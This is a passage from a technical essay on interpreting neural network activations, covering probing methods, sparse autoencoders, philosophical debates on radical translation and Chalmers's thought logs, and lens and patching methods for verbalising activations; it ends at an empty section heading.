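Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed counting how much effort a probe needs as well as how accurate it becomes. Suppose that Alice has the activations and their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. She sends a first block of t₁ labels without compression, at log₂K bits each if there are K possible labels. Both of them train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next one. They then retrain on everything sent so far and continue. The total length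 is

L = t₁ log₂K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels in the next block | their activations)

where pᵢ is the probe after round i. If the activations are well organised for the task, even an early probe predicts well and the message is short. If the probe has to memorise, the early blocks cost a lot. For ELMo's first layer, a probe with two hidden layers was 97.5% accurate on real tags and 91.9% on random ones, but the real tags took 96 kilobits to send and the random ones 515. A different code, which charges directly for the probe's own weights, gave 85 and 470. At ELMo's input layer, which assigns each word a vector without looking at its context, the probe was actually more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%). The real tags still had the shorter description.

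Behind these corrections lies a puzzle about what a probe measures. In Shannon's information theory, no amount of processing can add information about a variable. A model's tenth layer can't contain more information about parts of speech than the sentence the model started with, so it is unclear why anybody should probe it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, answer by limiting the observer. Let V be the set of predictors that the observer may use. The uncertainty that remains about Y after seeing X is the lowest average penalty that any predictor in V can reach, and the usable information is the amount by which X lowers it:

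H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of E[−log f[x](y)]

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible function, this is Shannon's mutual information. With a smaller V, processing can create usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which determines the plain text but is of no use to a reader who can't break the cipher. Decrypting the message adds a great deal of usable information, even though it adds no Shannon information.

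The XOR network also increases usable information. Suppose V is the set of linear probes and all four inputs are equally likely. The best linear probe on x1 and x2 assigns a probability of one half to the correct answer for every input, so the inputs contain zero usable bits about XOR. The hidden layer contains one usable bit because XOR equals h1 − 2·h2, which lets a linear probe on h1 and h2 predict the answer with probability arbitrarily close to 1. The Shannon information about XOR is one bit in both the inputs and the hidden layer.

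On this view, choosing a type of probe means hypothesizing about the form in which the model holds the information. Linear probes are a natural choice for transformers because each attention or MLP sublayer begins by multiplying the residual stream by a matrix, much as a linear probe does. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, used this idea to separate what a layer adds from what the word alone provides. They trained one probe on the word's context-free vector together with the layer's activation, trained another on the same vector with zeros in place of the activation, and subtracted the second score from the first. Earlier methods had suggested that part-of-speech information fades in the later layers of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. With the new method, only the information that the word alone supplies faded, while the information that depends on context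 lasted much deeper into the network.

### Recoverable but unused

None of these refinements shows that the model uses the information a probe finds. In the XOR network, any probe that decodes x1 from h1 and h2 is right at most 75% of the time, because the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) both give h1 = 1 and h2 = 0. A probe can decode x1 from h3 with 100% accuracy, so a researcher who went by accuracy would conclude that the network represents x1 in h3. But as noted earlier, h3 has no effect on the output, which depends only on h1 and h2.

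Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, looked for the same gap in trained networks. They trained small sentence encoders, not modern language models, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the task, they used only pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so that tense could not help. Probes on the resulting models could still distinguish past from present in new sentences. For one type of encoder, the probe's accuracy was 82.8%, compared with 82.9% for a model trained on an equal number of ordinary pairs and 50% for guessing. Much of this accuracy came from the pretrained word vectors the models started with. When that type of encoder started with random vectors instead, accuracy fell to about 61%. Tense information had presumably been useful for the task that first produced the word vectors, and training on the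 new task did not remove it.

Elazar and colleagues tested more directly whether BERT uses a property, by removing it from the last layer and measuring how well the model could still predict words. They trained a linear probe for the property, projected the activations to erase the directions it relied on, and repeated this with new probes until no linear probe did better than guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. Removing coarse part-of-speech information cut word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while the control cut it only to 89.7%. A probe could also tell whether a word began a phrase, with 85.1% accuracy against 59.3% for guessing, but removing that information slightly raised word-prediction accuracy, from 94.0% to 94.2%. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removal reduced word-prediction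 accuracy.

In that experiment, BERT's input included the word it had to predict. When the word was hidden, as in BERT's training, removing the phrase-start information lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, and random removal lowered it to 57.5%. BERT may also have used the information only in layers before the last.

The removal method was too destructive. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the test for labels that describe the grammatical relations between words. After the original method's 779 projections, BERT predicted 8.7% of words correctly. But 779 random projections lowered accuracy further, to 4.7%, so the test could not show that the grammatical information mattered. A gentler method removed 41 directions, one per label, and lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 79.5%, while removing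 41 random directions did almost no harm. BERT therefore uses grammatical relations, but much less than the original result suggested. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues did not retest phrase boundaries because the data were unavailable. However, removing too much is unlikely to explain why removal did no harm, so this flaw does not undermine the phrase result.

More recent studies often examine cases where a model answers incorrectly but a probe finds the right answer. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) reports that probes on most layers of several language models could recover, with over 80% accuracy, how many times a letter occurs in a word. When a model answered incorrectly, probes could still decode the correct count from earlier layers. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer picked the right candidate on 73.9% of the trials that the model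 had got wrong, compared with about 2% for guessing. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), researchers disturbed models' activations at one place in a list of sentences. A probe could locate the disturbance even when the model's report of it was wrong.

The probe may have worked out these answers itself, from clues that the model could not combine. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) tries to address this objection with an intermediate measurement, which applies the model's own output matrix to its activations in place of a trained classifier. The difficult cases were sentences like "Anna promised Ben to leave", where the reader has to work out that Anna is the one leaving. In a model with 14 billion parameters, the trained probe was right every time, while the model's answers and its output matrix were each right 79.2% of the time. The paper concludes that the gap between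 the probe and the model's answers is not an artefact of the probe. At that size, however, the whole gap is between the trained probe and the output matrix, so the objection still applies.

Interventions give stronger evidence than probes alone. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) trained probes on models' activations at the end of a prompt to predict which animal the model was about to name, and the probes did fairly well for three of the models. If the models relied on the information the probes found, copying the final activations from one prompt into another should have changed the animal to match. Copying them produced the matching animal less than 10% of the time and any change less than 30% of the time.

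Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, followed the gap through training in Pythia, a family of open models with intermediate copies available from training. At all six sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, probes could read the chosen variables almost perfectly after 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps. Xun then pushed the activations along the probe's direction. In 43 of 48 combinations of model size and training stage, the effect on the answer was not clearly different from that of equally large pushes in random directions. Xun identified this pattern from the data afterwards, as the results for the study's two pre-registered hypotheses, about how the timing depends on model size and on training, were indeterminate.

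Failing to steer a model along a probe's direction is weaker evidence that the model doesn't use the information than removing the information without harm. In the XOR network, a probe that checks whether h1 is above 1.5 always correctly identifies whether both inputs are 1. On the input (1, 0), raising h1 from 1 to 2 changes the probe's result to yes, but the network's output rises to 2 instead of falling to 0. Steering fails here even though the network uses the fact that both inputs are 1, because it does so through h2, which the probe doesn't read.

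### The objection from neuroscience

Neuroscientists also train classifiers on internal states, and they have argued about the same inference for longer. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) call it the "decoder's dictum", the claim that if one can decode information from patterns of neural activity, that is strong evidence about what those patterns represent. They think the dictum is false, mainly because experimenters seldom know which information their classifier relies on. There is also the familiar objection that a state can carry information without representing anything, as tree rings do.

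The primary visual cortex is a good test case for decoding because its code for orientation is fairly well understood. It contains columns of neurons that respond to lines at particular angles, and in humans these columns are about 2 mm wide. A brain scanner typically averages activity over blocks more than 2 mm on a side, which should blur the columns together, yet classifiers can still identify the tilt of a striped pattern from a scan. They may be using slight unevenness in how the blocks sample the columns. They may also be using a large-scale bias in the brain's map of the visual field or activity caused by the edges of the picture, neither of which has much to do with the columns. The direction of motion is also easier to decode from the primary visual cortex, where fewer than half the cells are sensitive to motion, than from another area where most cells encode it.

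A decoder can succeed while assuming the wrong code. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* describes a simulation that decoded the binary representation of numbers from features of their decimal form. The decoding worked because the two systems correspond systematically, even though they represent numbers differently. In *Multivariate pattern analysis and the search for neural representations*, Gessell, Geib and De Brigard also dispute that pattern classifiers reveal which activity represents which category.

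Ritchie and colleagues argue that neither very accurate decoding nor decoding that also predicts the subject's behaviour is enough to show that activity represents the decoded information. Behaviour does help narrow down the candidate areas. In a study cited by Hu and colleagues, the category of a seen object could be decoded across much of the visual system, but only some of those areas predicted how people categorised it. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019) say that activity represents something if its function is to convey that information to other regions, which use it to produce successful behaviour. This is stricter than the view in an earlier paper by Kriegeskorte and Bandettini, which described decoding as reading out "representational content". Ritchie and colleagues quote that paper as an example of the dictum.

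Brette (2018), in *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?*, objects to describing neural activity as a code. An experimenter who knows which stimuli she presented can look up what a burst of activity corresponds to, but the rest of the brain has no such record. Brette holds that the metaphor fits neither the brain's causal structure nor what cognition requires of a representation, so it cannot be the basis of a theory of brain function. The published commentaries were divided. Defenders of coding argued that dividing a system into parts that encode and parts that decode is a coherent way to describe causes, and that neuroscientists can't build their models without it. *Is coding a relevant metaphor for building AI?* (2019) makes the milder claim that coding is not a sufficient guide for building a system that learns to pursue goals in a changing environment. Reeke (2019), in *Not just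 a bad metaphor*, goes further than Brette and denies that the brain contains algorithms at all, because an algorithm handles signals without regard to their meaning.

The objection to the dictum also applies to artificial networks, as the experiments on language models confirm, but Reeke's argument does not, because these networks carry out predefined operations. The objection is easier to deal with in artificial networks than in brains. Nobody has a complete record of what each brain region does with the signals it receives, whereas a researcher can inspect the weights on an artificial unit's outgoing connections, as with h3. Large models have too many such weights for inspection to be enough, but she can still change an activation and rerun the model on the same input.

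### Decoding without choosing the variable first

Probes detect only the information that researchers choose to look for. An alternative is to approximately reconstruct the input from a layer's activations and see which details remain. *Explaining Neural Networks by Decoding Layer Activations* (Schneider and Vlachos, 2020) applies this method to networks that classify small pictures of clothing. Because image decoders also introduce blur, Schneider and Vlachos trained a reference network of the same design only to reproduce the picture. They attributed a difference between the original and the reconstruction to the classifier only if the reference network did not share it. In one example, the classifier mistook a sandal for a sneaker. The picture reconstructed from one of its late layers had lost the gaps between the straps, while the reference network's reconstruction still showed a sandal.

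Text offers no such picture, and superposition makes a language model's activations harder to separate into features. A d-dimensional space has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent many more features than that by giving them directions that overlap a little, which works as long as only a few features are active at once. Suppose three features share a plane, with their directions 120 degrees apart. If only the first is active, with strength 1, projecting the activation vector onto the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a ReLU removes the two false readings. If two are active at that strength, the reading for each of them drops to 0.5. If all three are, they cancel out, so every reading is zero.

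A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this packing. It is a small network that rewrites an activation h as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Its first half computes how active each entry is, and its second half adds up the entries' directions:

f = ReLU(W_e h + b_e)

ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_k d_k + b_d

Training adjusts the weights and the directions dᵢ, each kept at length one, to minimise

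‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_k)

averaged over a large number of activations. The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector. The second penalises activity, so most entries stay at zero on any given input. A larger λ gives shorter lists of active entries and a less accurate reconstruction. Some newer versions replace the second term with a fixed limit on how many entries may be active.

Training gives each entry a direction but no name. To label an entry, a person or a language model reads the passages where it is most active and writes down what they seem to have in common, such as "legal deadlines". The label is a hypothesis, which can be tested by predicting where the entry will be active in new text. A label can describe something more sophisticated than what the entry actually tracks. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which features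 selected as signs of reasoning often turned out to track particular words. It also cites evaluations in which sparse autoencoders did not consistently beat simpler probes.

Tiwari and colleagues used a dictionary to compare what a probe reads with what the model uses. The probe distinguished true statements from false ones, and the model was Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, instructed to answer falsely. They ranked the 16,384 entries of one layer's dictionary by how closely each entry's direction lined up with the probe's, and again by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to the entry. The two top-200 lists shared only 22 entries. Subtracting such shared entries from the activations flipped up to 27% of the model's answers, compared with 6% for an equal number of entries that only the probe ranking placed in its top 200, and 1% for random entries.

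The gap was smaller, 12.2% for the shared entries against 8.5% for the probe's own, when they chose the entries on one half of the data and tested them on the other. Their first ranking also ignored how active each entry was. Selecting entries with activity taken into account flipped 17.6% of answers, compared with 6.1% for the same number of entries from the top of the first ranking. The probe's weights alone were therefore a poor guide to what the model used, but combining the probe with activity data worked much better. Even the effective entries didn't make the model honest. In one test, 86 of the 90 answers that changed went from "True" to "False", whatever the facts were.

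### Different runs, different dictionaries

All this is less reassuring if there is no single dictionary to find, and Hu and colleagues cite two results that suggest there isn't one. Leask and colleagues (2025) found that the features from sparse autoencoders are not a unique decomposition of a model's activity. Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders from independent training runs and found that individual features may be unstable, although the subspaces they occupy are reproducible. For example, two runs may find the same plane in activation space but divide it along different axes.

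The objective helps to explain this. Suppose a model has perpendicular directions for "red" and "square", each of length one, and both are active with strength 1. A dictionary with separate entries for the two incurs a penalty of λ(1 + 1) = 2λ. If a dictionary instead has a single "red square" entry that points halfway between them, it can rebuild the same vector with an activity of √2, for a penalty of only about 1.41λ. If red squares are common and the dictionary has room, training will favour the combined entry even though the model may handle colour and shape separately. Changing the size of the dictionary or the value of λ can therefore change which concepts appear in it. Training also begins from random weights, so two runs may reach different solutions.

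A labelled entry is thus partly a fact about the model and partly a fact about one training run of the autoencoder. Anyone who reports that a model "has a feature for" something should at least check whether it reappears in another run, or make the claim about the subspace instead. (Whole explanations can be non-unique too, which is a larger problem.)

### Reading the codes from the weights

Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, also criticize sparse autoencoders because the circuits that researchers build from them show which features influenced which others on a particular input, but not what function connects the features or how the network computes it. They propose to find the features in the weights instead, without running the model or training a second network. They look mainly at whether each weight is positive, negative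 or zero, rather than at its exact value.

Their hypothesis, which they call feature channel coding, is that a network assigns each feature a small set of neurons as its code. Any inputs that the feature combines have matching patterns of weights into those neurons. In one of their examples, a layer has to compute several conditions at once, among them "x3 and x6". The weights from x3 and from x6 are both 1 at neurons 4 and 10 and 0 everywhere else. Each of those two neurons then computes ReLU(x3 + x6 − 1), which is 1 only if both inputs are 1. (The unit h2 in the XOR network applies the same formula to x1 and x2, so it is a code with only one neuron.)

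Spreading each condition over several neurons allows different conditions to share neurons. Suppose that neuron 4 also belongs to the code for "x2 and x4". If x2 and x3 are 1 and the other inputs are 0, neuron 4 becomes active although neither condition holds. But neuron 10 stays at zero, so the full code for "x3 and x6" does not appear, and a later layer can ignore neuron 4's activity. Neuron 4 looks polysemantic on its own, but the matching columns of weights show which conditions it helps encode.

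Adler and colleagues found that networks trained on Boolean formulas (combinations of "and", "or" and "not") by ordinary gradient descent had learned such codes without anyone building them in. For formulas that join several "and" conditions with "or" and contain no "not", and for a simple one-dimensional version of a vision task, they recovered the complete codes and the computation from the weights alone. They could also observe the codes forming during training. When they made the formulas more complex, accuracy broke down as the network ran out of room for codes with little overlap, and the network did not seem to have another method.

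In deeper networks, each layer has to decode the previous layer's codes and produce its own. Adler and colleagues therefore treat a layer's weight matrix as a product W = CD, in which D separates the incoming features and C writes them into new codes. They argue that a sparse autoencoder works because it approximates D. Most of their evidence comes from networks with a single hidden layer, and they call their attempts to disentangle anything more complex preliminary.

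## What would make a translation of internal states correct

Researchers can score a probe because they already know the right answer for each test sentence. A translation of an internal state consists of sentences that nobody listed in advance, so researchers have no known answers to check it against and first need to decide what would make it correct.

A translation of a network's internal vectors into English can't be checked against parallel texts or by a bilingual speaker, because neither exists. People who build translation software for human languages have both, so they can mostly avoid the question of what makes a translation correct. They train a model on parallel texts, such as the same speech in French and English, to produce the English sentence most likely to accompany the French one, and they can ask a bilingual speaker if they doubt the result.

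Recording what a person says and what a network sends in the same situation would not produce parallel texts either, because the two messages may convey different information. In one of the games in *Translating Neuralese*, two cars have to cross a junction without seeing each other. One driver might report her coordinates at every step, while another might only say when he is entering or leaving the junction. A dictionary that paired their messages would translate a set of coordinates as "I am entering".

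### Same belief, same meaning

Andreas, Dragan and Klein's solution was to compare what a listener could infer from each message. Suppose that the speaker observes x_a and sends the message z, and that the listener observes x_b. The listener's belief distribution gives the probability of each situation the speaker might be in:

β(z, x_b) = p(x_a | z, x_b) = p(z | x_a) p(x_a, x_b) / Σ p(z | x′_a) p(x′_a, x_b)

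The sum runs over all the speaker's possible situations x′_a. This is Bayes' rule, so a situation gets more weight the more common it is and the more likely a speaker in it would be to send z. Andreas, Dragan and Klein estimated p(z | x_a) for the network with a model trained to imitate its messages, and for people with a model fitted to human descriptions and to transcripts of people playing.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one belief distribution is from another. It is zero if they are identical and grows as they differ:

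D_KL(β ‖ β′) = Σ β(x_a) log(β(x_a) / β′(x_a))

The score q for translating z as z′ is the expected divergence over the situations in which speakers would use the messages, and the translation of a network's message z_r is the human message z_h with the lowest score:

q(z, z′) = E[D_KL(β(z, X_b) ‖ β(z′, X_b)) | z, z′]

tr(z_r) = arg min over z_h of q(z_r, z_h)

Computing q exactly would mean summing over every possible pair of observations, so they estimated it from a sample.

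The belief rule can find a good translation that people rarely use. Suppose most people describe colours by hue and a few by lightness, and a network has learned to communicate lightness. Ordinary translation software would choose whatever people most often say about the same colours, usually a hue. The belief rule would choose "pale" or "dark", because a listener learns the same thing from those words as from the network's message.

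### Preserving the belief or the action

A translation could instead count as correct if it makes the listener do the right thing. Andreas, Dragan and Klein use an example with three shapes to show that the two standards can conflict. One language has a name for each shape, and the other has only the words "few" and "many", for the number of sides. The speaker knows which shape is the target, and the listener has to pull a lever marked "large" or "small" to match the target's size.

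| Target | Size | Word in the poorer language |
|---|---|---|
| A shape with few sides | Large | few |
| The hexagon | Large | many |
| Another shape with many sides | Small | many |

Speakers of the richer language can always succeed, but speakers of the poorer one succeed at most two times out of three, because "many" covers both a large shape and a small one.

We could translate "hexagon" into the poorer language as "many" or "few". A listener who hears "many" gives the hexagon a probability of one half, so the divergence from the original belief is log 2, or about 0.69. If she hears "few", she gives it a probability of zero, and the divergence is infinite. "Many" is therefore the belief-preserving translation, but it leaves her unsure which lever to pull. "Few" makes her pull the right lever, because the only shape with few sides is also large, but it makes her certain of the wrong shape.

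An engineer who only wants people and networks to work together might prefer "few" as the translation. Andreas, Dragan and Klein wanted people to form true beliefs about what a network represents, so they chose to preserve beliefs.

This choice also limits how much reward the listener can lose by relying on the translation. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and the expected divergence is at most D, a rational listener who hears the translation earns on average at most √(2D) less than one who understands the original. For D = 0.02, the limit is √0.04 = 0.2, a fifth of the reward range.

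The proof begins with Pinsker's inequality, which implies that the two listeners' beliefs differ by at most √(D/2) in total variation, here 0.1. The expected reward of any action therefore differs by at most 0.1 between the two beliefs. So the action the original listener would choose looks at most 0.1 worse to the listener who hears the translation. She chooses an action that looks at least as good to her, and its real value is at most 0.1 lower than it looks, so her total loss is at most 0.2.

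The guarantee applies only to a simplified game with one message and one action, and only to a listener who chooses the best action given her beliefs. It is useful only for small divergences. At D = 0.5 the bound is already as large as the whole reward range, so it gives no guarantee about translating "hexagon" as "many".

### How well it worked in games

Andreas, Dragan and Klein tested the method on networks that described colours, described photographs of birds, or drove the two cars. They scored a translation by whether a simulated human listener could use it to pick the speaker's real situation from two options. The simulation agreed with real people 83% of the time for colours and 77% for the other two tasks.

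For colours and birds, belief matching did better than choosing either a random phrase or the most likely one. The simulated listener did slightly better with the network's translated colour messages than with people's own descriptions, which suggests that the network found a better strategy. The driving messages were much harder to translate. Listeners picked the right situation 57% of the time from translated network messages, compared with 50% for random phrases and 45% for the most likely ones. When both players were networks and needed no translation, the figure was 85%, so the translations lost most of what the messages could convey.

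In these games, the experimenters also knew which situations the speaker could be in, and they had a fixed stock of human phrases to choose from. We have neither when we try to translate a language model's activations, and natural language autoencoders have to compose their own sentences.

It is also unclear who the listener would be. If a model's activations at some layer are different for every prompt, an ideal listener could work out the exact prompt from them. The translation that best preserved her belief would then be the prompt itself, which the researcher already had. We could instead treat the model's later layers as the listener, since they use the activations. But then we would need to know what the later layers "believe", which is the sort of thing we wanted to learn from the translation.

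### Quine's rabbit

Philosophers had already asked whether a translation made without dictionaries or bilingual speakers could be uniquely correct. In 1960, W. V. O. Quine imagined a translator among people whose language she does not know at all. A rabbit runs past and someone says "gavagai". She guesses that the word means "rabbit", and tests this by asking "gavagai?" in other situations to see whether people agree. But an undetached part of a rabbit is present whenever a rabbit is, so "undetached rabbit part" fits every answer equally well.

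The linguist might point to the rabbit's ear and then its foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, Quine replied that this assumes she has correctly translated "is the same as". If those words mean "is part of the same rabbit as", the answer "yes" is also consistent with "gavagai" referring to rabbit parts.

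Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is right. The linguist Noam Chomsky objected that evidence never singles out one theory in any science, yet nobody infers from this that there are no facts about tables and trees. Quine answered that translation is different, because the choice between translations would remain open even after we had settled on a complete theory of the physical world. He still thought that people could translate well in practice, by choosing the translation that makes conversation easiest.

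Quine's translator could observe only what people said and did. Someone translating a network's states can also see every weight and activation, but even these don't always determine which translation is right. Suppose each input to the XOR network is 1 when its switch is on. The unit h2 is active only when both inputs are 1, so its activity means "both switches are on". If someone rewires the switches so that 1 means off, activity in h2 means "both switches are off". The output is still 1 when exactly one switch is on, because exactly one is then off. All thirteen stored numbers and the effects of changing any activation are also the same, so only the wiring outside the network shows which translation is right.

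Other rival translations would still fit the evidence even after someone inspected the wiring. A switch is on exactly when its contacts touch, so "both switches are on" and "both pairs of contacts are touching" fit all the same evidence. This is the kind of indeterminacy in the rabbit example, and it matters much less in practice because both translations would lead a reader to expect the same things. *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy* argues that indeterminacy comes in degrees and is probably not very high. That seems plausible for networks, as long as the translator is allowed to use facts about their surroundings.

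### Davidson and the principle of charity

The rabbit example leaves out a complication that concerned Quine's student Donald Davidson. Whether someone accepts a sentence depends on both what she means by it and what she believes, so an interpreter has to work out both from the same evidence. Davidson called this task radical interpretation. His solution was a principle of charity, under which the interpreter should make the speaker as intelligible as possible, usually by assuming that she is rational and believes much the same things as we do. If she says "Es regnet" whenever it is raining nearby, the interpreter assumes that she believes it is raining and infers what the words mean.

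The principle of charity does not always settle which interpretation is correct. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Davidson's example of a speaker who calls emeralds and other green things "blue". She may mean green and be right about emeralds, or mean blue and be wrong about them. Davidson thought either interpretation would do if used consistently, just as one can measure temperature in Fahrenheit or Celsius. The comparison is not very convincing here, because converting between temperature scales never turns a true statement into a false one, whereas the two interpretations give opposite answers about whether the speaker is mistaken.

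A network's activations could help in such a case. Suppose a model that labels photographs calls emeralds "blue". If emeralds and grass put its middle layers into similar states, and its last layer turns that state into the word "blue", the model is probably using the word oddly. If emeralds instead produce the same state as sapphires and clear skies, it has probably misjudged the colour. Davidson's interpreter could use only behaviour, but the philosopher David Lewis allowed the interpreter every physical fact about the subject.

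Lewis also added constraints. For example, the beliefs and desires we attribute to someone should give him reasons for what he does. In later work, Lewis held that words refer to natural properties where possible, so "green" means green and not "green until a certain date and blue afterwards". He expected that no two radically different interpretations would meet all his constraints perfectly. If two did, he would conclude that some constraint was still missing. This is a reasonable research policy, but it doesn't prove that a unique interpretation exists.

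Charity is a riskier assumption for AI systems than for people. We have good reason to think that a stranger wants and believes roughly what we would in her place, but much less reason to think this of a neural network. A team checking whether a model has strange goals can't start by assuming that its goals are normal.

### Chalmers's thought log

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, applies this tradition to AI systems. He wants to explain what they do by attributing propositional attitudes to them, and calls this propositional interpretability. A propositional attitude is a relation to a proposition, such as believing that it is hot outside, wanting it to be hot outside, or having some credence (degree of belief) that it is hot outside.

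Lists of active concepts, like those from a sparse autoencoder, are not enough to translate an internal state. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even when the whole proposition is known, the model might hold it as a goal, a belief or a supposition, and it matters a great deal whether a model believes that a war has started or aims to start one.

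Chalmers's long-term goal is a "thought log", a running record of a system's most relevant attitudes. For a chess program, it might list the goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, and the goal of making that move. The log would be based on the system's weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, and on relevant facts about its environment. Chalmers locates active judgements in the activations. He locates standing beliefs, which a person has even while asleep, in the weights. A translation of activations alone would therefore miss beliefs that the model isn't currently using.

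Two kinds of evidence could help to choose between rival logs: information (what a state correlates with under the relevant conditions) and use (what the state makes the system do). Use alone can be insufficient. A program that has the goal of winning and the belief that moving the queen to f8 wins will make that move, but so will a program that has the goal of losing and the belief that the move loses. But if the disputed state occurs mainly when the move does win, then it carries information about winning. If strengthening the state also makes the program more likely to choose the move, then the program acts on that information as if winning were its goal.

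The same evidence can show that a translation is too strong. Chalmers discusses work by Meng and colleagues, who edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, which supports saying that it "believes" the tower is there. But when researchers gave such a model the words "Rome has a tower called", it did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower". The edited state therefore seems safer to translate as "The model tends to say 'Rome' after mentions of the Eiffel Tower" than as "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome".

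Chalmers acknowledges that we don't have a complete theory of what gives a state its content. The information a state carries explains its content well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, and the way a state is used often fits several interpretations. Current methods deal mainly with beliefs, and it is not obvious how to extend them to goals.

*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026), a conference abstract, argues that the whole project may fail for Quine's reason. Several incompatible sets of beliefs and desires might make equally good sense of an agent's behaviour and internal organisation. A thought log would then depend partly on the interpreter's prior choices. The argument targets the view that having a belief is just being best interpreted as having it. Chalmers can avoid some of its force by also relying on information, which rules out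 rival interpretations such as the one in which the program wants to lose. But nobody has shown that information and use together would always leave only one log.

*AI Wellbeing* (2025) notes that if being interpretable as having beliefs were enough for having them, even thermometers might qualify. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's answer is that the interpretation must explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would. Chalmers is willing to say that a thermostat has a goal in a broad sense that doesn't require a mind, and his later *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* uses the terms "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires" for language models. Someone judging a thought log can still apply Dennett's condition by checking whether the log predicts the model's behaviour better than a plain description of the mechanism does.

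### Do internal states have sentence-like content?

All of this assumes that sentences can suitably describe what a network's states mean. Many connectionists, who explain thinking in terms of networks of simple units, doubt this. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) explains that they see cognition as graded activity spread across a network, which seems to conflict with the idea of a "language of thought" whose separate symbols the mind combines by rules.

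*Large Language Models are not Models of Natural Language* (2021) applies a similar argument to deep networks. A symbolic system can derive P from "P and Q" because an operation can pick out P as a part of the longer expression. According to the paper, there are good reasons to think that deep networks have no such parts, and that similar vectors instead have similar effects. If so, a translator who writes "the key is in the chest" may be adding structure that the state doesn't have.

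Chalmers replies that attributing attitudes to a system does not require a language of thought. A mouse may represent its surroundings with something like a map. A map contains no sentences, but it can be right or wrong about the world, and we can truly say that it shows the station north of the river. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) argues that language models meet key conditions of several philosophical theories of representation, including those based on information, causes and structural resemblance.

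Some networks may also have more sentence-like structure than the objection allows. Chalmers cites work by Feng and colleagues on a language model that had read about who lived where. They trained one probe to find names and another to find countries, then matched each name with the country whose vector shared its values in a particular subspace. This let them recover propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". The method works only for propositions in a few forms chosen in advance, and Williams and colleagues still consider it an open question whether and how models build propositions out of simpler representations.

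The reply justifies describing a state in sentences, but it doesn't determine which sentences to write. A single map supports countless true statements about distances and directions, and a translator has to select a few. Beliefs raise the same problem, since anyone who believes P arguably also believes "P or Q" for every Q. Chalmers suggests logging only active or important attitudes. Even then, one network might store "P or Q" directly while another stores P and derives "P or Q" when asked. The same log entry could describe both networks, although they compute the answer differently and might fail in different situations.

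Chalmers also accepts that some of a system's propositions may have no equivalent in any human language, and that recording them might require new notation. Even the best English translation of such a proposition could leave out part of its content.

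## Training language models to translate activations

A language model turns activations into words whenever it produces text. Researchers have tried to apply this ability to activations from the middle of a network, with methods that range from reusing the model's output matrix to training two more language models. More training gives fuller, more readable text, but also more opportunity for the translating model to make things up.

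### Reusing the output layer

The logit lens, which dates from 2020, needs no training at all. It takes the step that turns a transformer's final residual stream into scores for the next token, and applies it to an activation h from an earlier layer:

scores = W_U · norm(h)

Here norm is the model's usual rescaling and W_U is its output matrix. The researcher then reads the highest-scoring tokens, often the top 30. Each layer adds to the same running total, so an intermediate state may be close enough to the final one for these tokens to make sense.

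The logit lens applies a model's output matrix directly to the activations of intermediate layers, which doesn't work well in some models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo, a model with 2.7 billion parameters. The paper's tuned lens first applies a small trained correction that converts each layer's activations into the form the output matrix expects. With this correction, the earlier layers also gave interpretable predictions.

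Both lenses return a ranked list of single tokens. If "Russian" is near the top, the model may be about to write that word, may be processing a text about Russia, or may have inferred something about the user, and the list doesn't show which.

### Patching an activation into a prompt

A researcher can get a description of an activation in sentences by putting the activation into a prompt. She asks a copy of the model to describe X, replaces the vector at X with the activation, and lets the copy continue as if X were an ordinary word. Patchscopes and SelfIE, two methods from 2024, do this without any training.

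The copy has never received a mid-layer activation in place of a word, and it usually interprets it poorly. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on the last activation from short texts that Llama 3.1 8B had processed, asking about the gist and details of each text. On a scale from 0 to 1, Patchscopes scored 0.03 and SelfIE 0.12. LatentQA and activation oracles, which train the copy for this task, scored 0.48 and 0.42.

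### Activation oracles

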